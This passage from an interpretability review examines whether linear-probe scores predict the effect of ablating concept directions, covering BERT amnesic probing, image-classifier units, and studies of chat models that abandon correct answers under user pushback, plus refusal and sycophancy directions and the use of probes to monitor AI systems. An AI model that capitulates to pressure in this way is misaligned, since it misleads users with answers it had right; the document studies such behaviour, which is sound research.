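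| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. This is good evidence that BERT's final step does not need it, although earlier layers may have already used it.

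Elazar and colleagues also concluded that, in general, probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for the task. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy is −0.09, but with only six properties, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.84 to 0.78. The data are therefore compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

The correlation also depends on how we score the probes. The probe for names has the highest accuracy, but it beats always guessing the most common label by only 7 points, while the probe for 45 parts of speech beats that baseline by 76. If we rank the properties by this margin instead of by accuracy, the correlation with damage rises to 0.77.

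A more serious problem is that the six properties rank in exactly the same order by number of directions removed as by damage. BERT has 768 numbers per activation, so removing 738 directions would ruin its predictions whatever those directions encoded. If we subtract the damage from removing random directions, 44 points remain for the finer parts of speech, 28 for the coarser ones, 9 for names and 5 for grammatical roles. This excess damage has a rank correlation of 0.59 with probe accuracy. Elazar and colleagues warn that the unequal removals make it hard to say which property matters most.

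Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three. With LEACE, which removed at most 45 directions, word accuracy fell by 7 points for grammatical roles, 23 for the finer parts of speech and 4 for the coarser ones, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. Most of the 87-point loss for grammatical roles therefore came from the original method's crude erasure.

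Erasing the coarser parts of speech, the most readable of the three properties, now did the least damage. However, a fine label such as "plural noun" implies the coarse label "noun", so erasing the fine labels should remove the coarse ones along with other information. We would therefore expect erasing the fine labels to do more damage, whatever the probes' accuracy.

In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues kept the amount of erasure constant, using 60 rounds of projection each time to remove the distinction between one part of speech and all the others. Before any erasure, BERT guessed hidden words with 57% accuracy. Removing the distinction between determiners (words such as "the") and other words lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 1.2 for nouns and at most 0.9 for random directions. This would be a much fairer comparison than the one in the table if it included a separation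 score for each of the eleven parts of speech they tested.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Other researchers ablated single units, each of which is one number in a layer's activation. A unit is selective if it responds more strongly to one class of image than to others. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews experiments in which a unit's selectivity had little relationship to the overall loss of accuracy after ablation. Selectivity correlated weakly with the loss of accuracy on the most affected class, with a magnitude of about 0.22. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes similarly mixed results for language. In one experiment, ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. In another, ablating a "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

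Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, ablated groups of units instead. They tested 50 image classes in AlexNet and eight in each of three other image classifiers. For each class, they sorted the units in a layer into sixteen equal groups by selectivity and average activity. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

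Probes did best on the units most selective for the class and on those most selective against it. Zeroing the units selective against the class had no effect. Among the units selective for it, the most active group did by far the most damage when zeroed. The bookcase class fell almost 300 places after one such ablation, while the class for juncos, a kind of bird, never fell more than 60.

Much of this mismatch comes from the size of the edit. Units selective against bookcases tend to have low activations on bookcase images, so setting them to zero changes little. A probe can still use those low activations to recognise a bookcase. The groups contained equal numbers of units, but ablating them changed the activations by very different amounts.

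Redundancy also makes single units look less important than they are. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating one readable unit changed a model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature over many units, and recommends ablating directions instead. The older unit experiments are therefore weak evidence about concept directions.

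### Three directions for giving up a correct answer

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) made a more direct comparison in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, the study whose validation gate the first section described. They asked eight chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, up to 568 trivia questions each. After each answer they pushed back, for example by asking whether the model was certain. They call it a flip if the model then replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and a hold if it keeps the correct answer.

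A direction computed from all flips and holds might only separate hard questions from easy ones. So they used only questions that produced both outcomes, took the difference in activations within each question, and averaged the differences. To score the direction, they left out one question at a time and tested a direction computed from the rest. The direction passed the gate if its AUROC at the best layer was at least 0.70, a minimum they set before collecting any data, and also beat a threshold computed from shuffled labels.

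The five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer failed, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.68. The three larger models passed. Aamir and Bin Adil then ablated the directions at every layer in two passing models and one failing model, testing on questions they had not used to compute the directions.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before ablation | Change in flip rate (points) | 95% confidence interval | Standard error |
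|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (pass) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (pass) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 | 1.8 |

Each standard error is the width of its interval divided by 3.92. Only the last interval excludes zero, and it is reasonable evidence that Qwen2.5-7B's flips depend on something along this direction. The ablation removed about a quarter of them.

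Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that "probe quality, not statistical significance, predicts causal relevance". All three directions scored above their shuffled-label thresholds, so significance did not distinguish the one that worked from the other two, but the evidence that AUROC did is weak.

The best-separated direction reduced flips by 2.7 points more than the worst-separated one. The standard error of this difference is √(1.8² + 2.0²) = 2.7 points, so the two effects are one standard error apart. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so this ablation could have worked as well as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, although the paper describes it as having no effect. Detecting a true difference of 2.7 points with 80% probability would take about eight times as many questions.

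The two directions that passed the gate differ more clearly, by 6.2 points with a standard error of 2.5. Since both passed, separation can explain this difference only by how far each direction exceeded the threshold. But with only 75 to 84 usable questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so it is hard to tell 0.710 from 0.778.

The effects also don't increase steadily with AUROC, since the direction with the middle AUROC had the least favourable result. Even if AUROC were unrelated to the effect, the best-separated of three directions would have the largest effect one time in three.

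The difference between the models could have other explanations. The models vary in size, and the Llama model comes from a different family. The Llama model also got stuck repeating itself in 13% of its responses, with or without the ablation, because of the software used for the experiment. The negative control was a direction in another model, so it doesn't show whether ablating an arbitrary direction in Qwen2.5-7B would also have reduced flips.

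The AUROC may partly measure the wording of the pushback. Aamir and Bin Adil paired each question with each of four kinds of pushback only once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds. The direction could therefore partly separate emotional appeals from plain doubt. To check this, they computed a separate direction for each kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, these directions had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.50 with one another. Unrelated directions would have similarities near zero, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole AUROC, but it could still have raised it.

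Aamir and Bin Adil do not generalise a specific threshold from three models. Their plan also required ablating the direction in Qwen2.5-14B, which had passed with an AUROC of 0.720, but they postponed this because of the cost. They predict that the ablation will have no effect, and a clear effect would count against their account.

### High scores that fail and low scores that work

In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models. The paper treats three kinds of intervention separately because they support different conclusions.

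The first is steering. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate on questions about common misconceptions was 61% at the most negative setting and 52% at the most positive, a difference of 9.1 points. Random directions changed it by less than one point. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

The second is erasure, which reduced the probe's AUROC to about 0.5 in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary, but they measured only whether a probe could still detect correct answers. By the earlier criteria, this shows that erasure removed information a probe could detect, but not whether losing that information would cause the models to make more mistakes.

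The third is distributed alignment search, tested with subspaces of up to 32 dimensions. It worked best with one to five dimensions, depending on the model, and Cho and colleagues treat five as an upper bound. That bound is weaker than it seems, because a 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best five-dimensional one. The worse results with 32 dimensions therefore presumably come from difficulties in training the larger subspace rather than from the model itself.

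In an independent researcher's experiments on refusal and sycophancy, some directions detected a behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 and could steer it, but ablating them didn't reduce it. For refusal in a Gemma model, ablating the difference-of-means direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while ablating a probe's direction lowered it. For sycophancy in a Llama model, ablating the difference-of-means direction reduced the behaviour, but ablating the probe's direction didn't. The researcher argues that, for probes that monitor AI systems, ablation should be a standard test of whether the behaviour depends on the probe's direction.

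The proposed explanation is that a difference of means can pick up variation that accompanies the concept, such as sentence length. Removing the largest source of within-class variation and recomputing the direction changed the effect in Gemma from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 17. If so, a low cosine between the original and corrected directions would suggest that the original is a poor one to ablate. But the researcher chose the cutoff for this cosine using the same data it was meant to explain, and limits the claim to two features and four model families. The failures are better evidence that a high AUROC does not guarantee that ablation will work than that this cosine will predict success elsewhere.

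Low scores also don't reliably predict how much ablation will change behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. These experiments replaced whole activations, so they don't identify a direction to ablate.

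A probe can also score low because it uses one direction for every input, while an intervention can use a different direction for each. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a probe for a causal judgement task in a Qwen model had an AUROC of only 0.52. Yet rotating activations towards a direction computed separately for each question raised accuracy on that task from 56% to 86%. The researchers built these directions partly from activations that had already produced the right answer when transplanted, so some success was likely. When they averaged the directions over each task, the benefit disappeared.

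### A design that would answer the question

A better test would measure separation for many concepts in one model and ablate all of them, including those with poor separation scores. Comparing concepts within one model rules out differences in model size, training and software as explanations. Researchers could then repeat the test in other models to check whether the relationship holds within each.

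Noisy measurements weaken the observed correlation, so a study needs more concepts to detect it. Suppose the true effects of ablation have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across concepts, and each measured effect has a standard error of 2 points, about the same as in the capitulation study. A true correlation of 0.5 between separation and effect would then appear as about 0.35 in the measured data, and a study would need about 60 concepts to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

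Scherbakov and colleagues already have directions for 1,036 suitable concepts in each of three models. For every concept, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in its direction, so even close neighbours are distinguishable. Many of the concepts are still related, so a study should not count warmth and kindness, for example, as fully independent evidence.

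The concepts must also differ in how well they separate. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a probe with access to the full activations was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of a model, because the two tasks it distinguished used different vocabulary. Accuracy that doesn't vary can't predict differences in the effect of ablation, so using d′ instead would help.

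#### Held-out directions of equal quality

Researchers should compute each direction from one set of texts, score it on a second and measure the effect of ablation on a third. In a good example for a single behaviour, Jalal-Kamali computed two directions, each from half of the data. Their cosine similarity was 0.82, which implies that each had a similarity of about 0.9 with the true direction. Ablating one reduced the behaviour from 21 to 9 of 50 responses, and ablating the other reduced it from 23 to 5.

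With a fixed number of examples, however, the estimated directions for weakly encoded concepts would be less accurate, so ablating them would fail more often even if the model used every concept equally. These concepts need more examples. If that is impractical, researchers can at least compare each concept's directions from two halves of the data, as Jalal-Kamali did, and account for differences in accuracy.

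#### Ablations of equal size

Ablations that remove the same number of directions for each concept are not necessarily comparable. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removed two, four or eight directions that a probe used to read distances in a bracket task. This had no effect on behaviour, while removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy substantially. The paper concludes that the distances the probe reads do not drive the model's predictions. But if activations varied less along the probe's directions than along random ones, removing the probe's directions also changed the activations less.

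The opposite result is easier to interpret. *H-Probes* (2026) ablated a subspace from which probes could decode distances in a hierarchy. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, this lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.49 points, compared with 2.75 points for ablating a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

A better control for each concept would be an unrelated direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the concept's direction, so that both ablations move activations by the same average distance. Activations vary too little along ordinary random directions, as they did in Henry's comparison. Both ablations should also move activations towards their overall average, as LEACE does, instead of towards zero.

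To test whether separation predicts the effect of ablation, researchers must choose directions without regard to that effect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared features that influenced a probe with features that influenced the model's output, for four concepts in Llama-3.2-1B. Ablating the features that influenced only the probe changed none of the model's top predictions, while ablating those that influenced only the output changed all of them. This shows that the two sets can be distinct, but it is weak evidence on whether readability predicts an effect, because the researchers had already sorted the features by their influence on the output.

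#### A behavioural outcome with room to change

Each concept needs a behaviour that ablation can measurably change. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), GPT-2 small got 0% of arithmetic questions right and 99.5% of copying questions. Ablation couldn't lower the arithmetic score, and it could make the model much less confident at copying without changing any answers. The paper therefore measures log-probabilities, which can show that drop in confidence.

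Researchers could compare behaviours by reporting the share of the concept's natural effect that the ablation removes. If a concept normally raises the score of the relevant answer by 2 logits, but raises it by only 0.5 after ablation, the ablation has removed 75% of the effect. They should also measure the change on unrelated text to check for wider damage.

Every ablation needs a refit test too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tried to remove information about whether a statement was true by ablating up to eight directions, but at one layer the information was still readable, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00. The paper draws no conclusion from the lack of change in behaviour, which seems right, because the model could still have used the remaining information.

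Researchers could use these measurements to investigate why separation might predict the effect of ablation. If the relationship disappears when all the directions are equally accurate, separation matters mainly because it makes a direction easier to estimate. If it remains, they could test whether adding separation improves predictions based on each direction's downstream sensitivity.

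## How should a weak linear signal be interpreted?

A low separation score could mean that the model doesn't represent the concept, but it could also be low for several other reasons. More than one of these can apply at once.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent the concept | Copy whole activations between texts and see whether behaviour changes |
| The examples or labels are wrong | Have people check a sample, then correct the labels and score again |
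| The estimated direction is wrong | Compare directions from two halves of the data, and train a probe |
| The probe reads the wrong layer or token | Score every layer and several tokens |
| Only a few tokens carry the concept | Score each text by its highest-scoring token |
| The concept needs several dimensions, or differs between groups of examples | Train a nonlinear probe, and compute a direction for each group |
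| The concept is linear but small beside other variation | Divide the gap by the spread along the direction (d′), and measure the output's sensitivity |

### Labels and the choice of direction

Wrong labels lower an AUROC by a predictable amount. If a share α of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and a share β of those labelled negative are really positive, then for a fixed direction

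observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

This assumes that the mislabelled examples are otherwise typical of their true class.

We can apply the formula to *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, in which a language model judged whether each answer was right. One author graded 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Among responses that both graded as simply right or wrong, the author disagreed with 18% of the judge's "wrong" verdicts and 8% of its "right" ones. Given these error rates, perfect labels would raise the AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.632 to about 0.68. This correction is rough because half of the graded responses came from another model.

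Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) had already studied the same behaviour on a smaller scale in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. Their first set of labels marked no answers as wrong, because their software searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT". They noticed the error only because a small model appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly.

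A signal may be weak because the direction is poor, even if the labels are fine. Henry compared the difference of means with logistic regression on new texts, for 17 concepts in six models. The average AUROC was 0.965 for the difference of means and 0.998 for logistic regression. Most of this gap came from 22 of the 102 concept-model pairs, in which the difference of means scored below 0.95 and logistic regression improved on it by an average of 0.119. The low scores were concentrated in a few concepts, including causation and authorization. For these concepts, a low score along the difference of means isn't evidence that the model lacks them, although the logistic regression direction isn't necessarily a better one to ablate.

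### The wrong place, or only a few tokens

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best layer for reading capitulation was layer 5 in the first study and layer 23 in the second, which used more questions and more varied wording. With a signal this weak, which layer scores best may be mostly luck, so a low score at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

The right token to intervene on can also change with depth. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Changing the day at the "Monday" token altered the answer in early layers but stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

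Sometimes only a few tokens carry the concept clearly. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token of an image or text along a concept direction. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images with the concept had at least one token that did. The researchers call these very high-scoring tokens SuperActivators. According to their website, DebugML, fewer than one in five of the concept's tokens are SuperActivators in most samples.

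The strength of a measured signal can depend heavily on how token scores are combined. Suppose each text has 100 tokens whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a concept raises the scores of five tokens by 3. Scoring each text by one random token detects the concept with an AUROC of 0.52. Averaging all 100 scores gives 0.86, and taking the highest score gives 0.98.

Goldberg and colleagues found the same order in a Llama model. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. For objects in photographs, F1 was 0.36 using the last token, 0.67 using the average across tokens and 0.83 using the highest-scoring token. For emotions in text, the figures were 0.21, 0.28 and 0.45. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's tokens passed the threshold.

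They explain this pattern with an idealised attention head that reads and writes along the concept direction. If token i has score sᵢ, the head updates it to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ

where λ is the strength of the head and the attention weights aᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ) and add up to 1. The constant γ controls how strongly high-scoring tokens attend to each other. Take ten tokens, eight with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one update, the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap at the top has grown by 39% and the gap below it by 27%, so the highest token pulls away from the rest. After many updates, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among high scores shrink, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers to get that far.

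These results are about detecting concepts. They don't show that ablating a direction only at the highest-scoring tokens would change behaviour more.

### Circles, clusters and small features

Engels and colleagues found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two independent features, or into two that are never active together.

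Ablating one direction may do little to a concept encoded as a circle. If day k of the week lies at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), removing the first coordinate leaves the values 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78, so all seven days are still distinct. Linear scores also fail to detect some distinctions on a circle. Suppose a model placed summer and winter at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and spring and autumn at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The AUROC for separating summer and winter from spring and autumn would be 0.5 along every direction, but a probe that computed x² − y² would separate them perfectly.

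To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved an activation's position on it to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, which is good evidence that later layers get the day from the circle's plane. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so a clear circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task.

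Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle of days at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed little near each day's position and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. But Gupta and colleagues found that stating the hour shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Moving along the circle also barely changed the hour the model predicted. The circle therefore represents the day, but points between two days probably don't represent times.

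The model also doesn't necessarily use the circle to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds days with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts the result back into a day in late layers. A probe built for the circle might therefore score poorly in the middle of the calculation even though the model is using the information.

A concept can also form several clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe a classifier that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Tigers and zebras have stripes, but if the four clusters lie at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. They replaced the linear probe with a kernel classifier, which classifies an activation by how close it lies to known examples with and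 without the concept.

This failure should be rare in large models, though, because their activations have thousands of dimensions. If four tight clusters don't all lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate them however we label them. A more likely problem is that the concept has a different direction in each group of examples. Sonthalia and colleagues looked for this in 46 image models, using kinds of image such as handwritten digits and raised fingers. Within one kind of image, they found a consistent direction from "two" to "three" in every case. Directions carried over to another kind of image in only 47% of cases, and for the change from "dry" to "wet" in only 18%.

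Pooling groups whose differences point in different directions produces a weak score and a weak ablation. If four groups have equally long differences at right angles to each other, the average difference is half as long as each one. Ablating the average direction would leave 87% of the gap in every group. Computing a separate direction for each group would reveal the problem.

Finally, a concept can be linear and important but account for little of the variance. The clearest example is the small network described earlier, which Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard feature in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Adding or subtracting either feature's difference vector reversed the network's answers for that feature, and only extremely large edits affected the other feature. The hard feature needed a much smaller edit.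 Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones that the network had learned equally well. But in one type of image classifier, shape accounted for the most variance even though it was the hardest feature to learn.

### Checking the measurement

A positive control applies the same procedure to a distinction that the model must represent. Aamir and Bin Adil compared prompts with and without pushback and got an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models, which rules out a broken procedure. But pushback also makes a prompt longer, so it is far easier to detect than capitulation, and the result does not show that the procedure could detect a subtle distinction. A harder control would add a known direction to real activations with a d′ of, say, 0.5 and check how often the procedure finds it.

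A shuffled-label null repeats the procedure with randomly reassigned labels to find out what score to expect without a signal. The capitulation studies shuffled the labels within each question. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction's AUROC of 0.678 fell below the shuffling threshold, which was 0.686 with only 17 usable questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B's lower AUROC of 0.632 is better evidence of a signal because it exceeded its threshold, which was 0.580 with 61 questions.

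The null must include every choice the researcher makes. Aamir and Bin Adil reported the best of 28 layers for Qwen2.5-1.5B but used a threshold suited to a single layer. If the layers were independent, at least one would pass by chance about half the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true rate is lower. They handled this better when they searched the model's 336 attention heads, because they shuffled the labels repeatedly and took the best head each time. With the real labels, the best head had an AUROC of 0.677, higher than any layer, but 5% of the shuffles reached 0.678.

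A direction should also be scored on examples that weren't used to compute it. In a pilot with 52 responses to 13 questions, Aamir and Bin Adil got an AUROC of 0.81 on the responses used to compute the direction and 0.53 on questions they had left out. They left out whole questions because responses to the same question share most of their text.

Split-half agreement is the cosine similarity between directions from two halves of the data, which Henry recommends checking before an ablation. It averaged 0.97 in seven models but 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. If two halves agree with a cosine of r, two directions from datasets of the full size should agree with a cosine of about

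2r / (1 + r)

which gives 0.985 for the seven models and 0.86 for Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting this cosine from 1 and taking the square root gives the share of the true gap that ablation would leave. High agreement does not validate the labels, because the same mistake in both halves produces the same wrong direction twice.

A nonlinear probe can find circles and clusters, but it needs more data than a linear one and memorises more easily. Patching whole activations, as Henry did in Gemma-2, avoids choosing a direction or a type of probe. If patching one token changes nothing, the later layers may be getting the information from other tokens.

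### A worked case with an AUROC of about 0.62

Suppose a direction has an AUROC of 0.62 and ablating it seems to do nothing. Capitulation in Qwen2.5-1.5B is a similar case. Its direction has an AUROC of 0.632, and ablating it changed the flip rate by −2.1 percentage points. The first four steps use the published results, and the last three describe what further checks could show.

1. **Shuffled labels.** The AUROC is about 3.3 standard deviations above chance. Even allowing for 28 layers, luck would produce this only about once in 70 tries, if the null is roughly Gaussian. The activations probably contain some linear information about capitulation, so we can't report it as absent.
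2. **Positive control.** It passed, so the weak score is not due to broken software. We still don't know how well the procedure finds subtle concepts.
3. **Labels.** Correcting for grading errors raises the AUROC to about 0.68. The signal is still weak, but the score understated it.
4. **Size of the ablation's effect.** The confidence interval given earlier allows for a reduction of up to a quarter of the flips, so we can't conclude that the ablation does nothing.
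5. **Split-half agreement.** If it were 0.5, ablation would leave about 58% of the true gap, and its failure would tell us little. If it were 0.95, ablation would leave only 16%, and we could conclude that the model doesn't depend much on this direction.
6. **Refit test.** If new probes, linear and nonlinear, could no longer read capitulation after the ablation, this would be informative only if they had enough data, and 61 questions with four kinds of pushback give at most 244 responses.
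7. **Patching.** We would take two pushbacks to the same question, one that made the model flip and one that didn't, and copy the final prompt token's activation from the second run into the first. If the model then kept its answer, that activation carried the decision, and the direction had missed it. This is informative only before the last few layers, because copying the final activation simply copies the prediction of the next word.

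If split-half agreement were high, the new probes found nothing despite having enough data, and patching had no effect, we could conclude that this position contains a faint trace of capitulation that the model doesn't use. The decision might depend on other tokens, or form only as the model writes its reply.

Now suppose that another direction also has an AUROC of 0.62, but ablating it halves the flip rate. The low score would not make us doubt that the direction matters, but we would need to check what the ablation removed. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a d′ of 0.43, so if the classes are equally common, the concept accounts for less than 5% of the variance along the direction. We would therefore ablate an unrelated direction with the same variance. If that had no effect, and steering along the original direction could raise or lower the flip rate, we could conclude that capitulation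 depends on a small difference that the later layers are very sensitive to.

### When "not found" may be reported as "absent"

In their first study of Llama-3.2-1B, in September, Aamir and Bin Adil found an AUROC of 0.548, below the shuffled-label threshold of 0.581, so the signal counted as "not found". In November, with 84 usable questions instead of 40, they found an AUROC of 0.569, just above a threshold of 0.559, so the signal passed the same test. The second result could still be luck, since it was the best of 16 layers.

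Their conclusion is more careful in the first study, where they claim only that sycophancy has no single linear direction "of usable strength" at this scale, position and sample size, not that it has no internal representation. In the second, they call every failure below the 0.70 bar "a measured absence", although four of the five failing models scored above their shuffled-label thresholds and so lacked only a strong direction.

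For behaviour that a model shows, "absent" can only mean that a particular form of the information is missing, such as a single direction at the final token. Aamir and Bin Adil always took the model's most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined whether the model would give in, and the activations across the prompt's tokens had to contain enough information to determine the outcome.

A researcher can report that form as absent if the score's confidence interval excludes any separation large enough to matter and the procedure reliably finds artificial signals of that size. If the true AUROC is 0.5, it takes roughly 260 independent test examples per class to keep the upper end of a 95% interval at about 0.55. The check with artificial signals is necessary because a poorly estimated direction also scores near 0.5 on new texts, no matter how many are tested.

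Concluding that the model doesn't use a concept at all requires more evidence. Patching should have no effect at any layer or combination of tokens, on tasks where the concept ought to matter. Even then, probes can rule out only the forms of representation that someone thought to test. Lampinen and colleagues could measure every way their networks might represent a hard feature only because they had designed the feature themselves, and they consider such complete measurement impractical for most natural systems.
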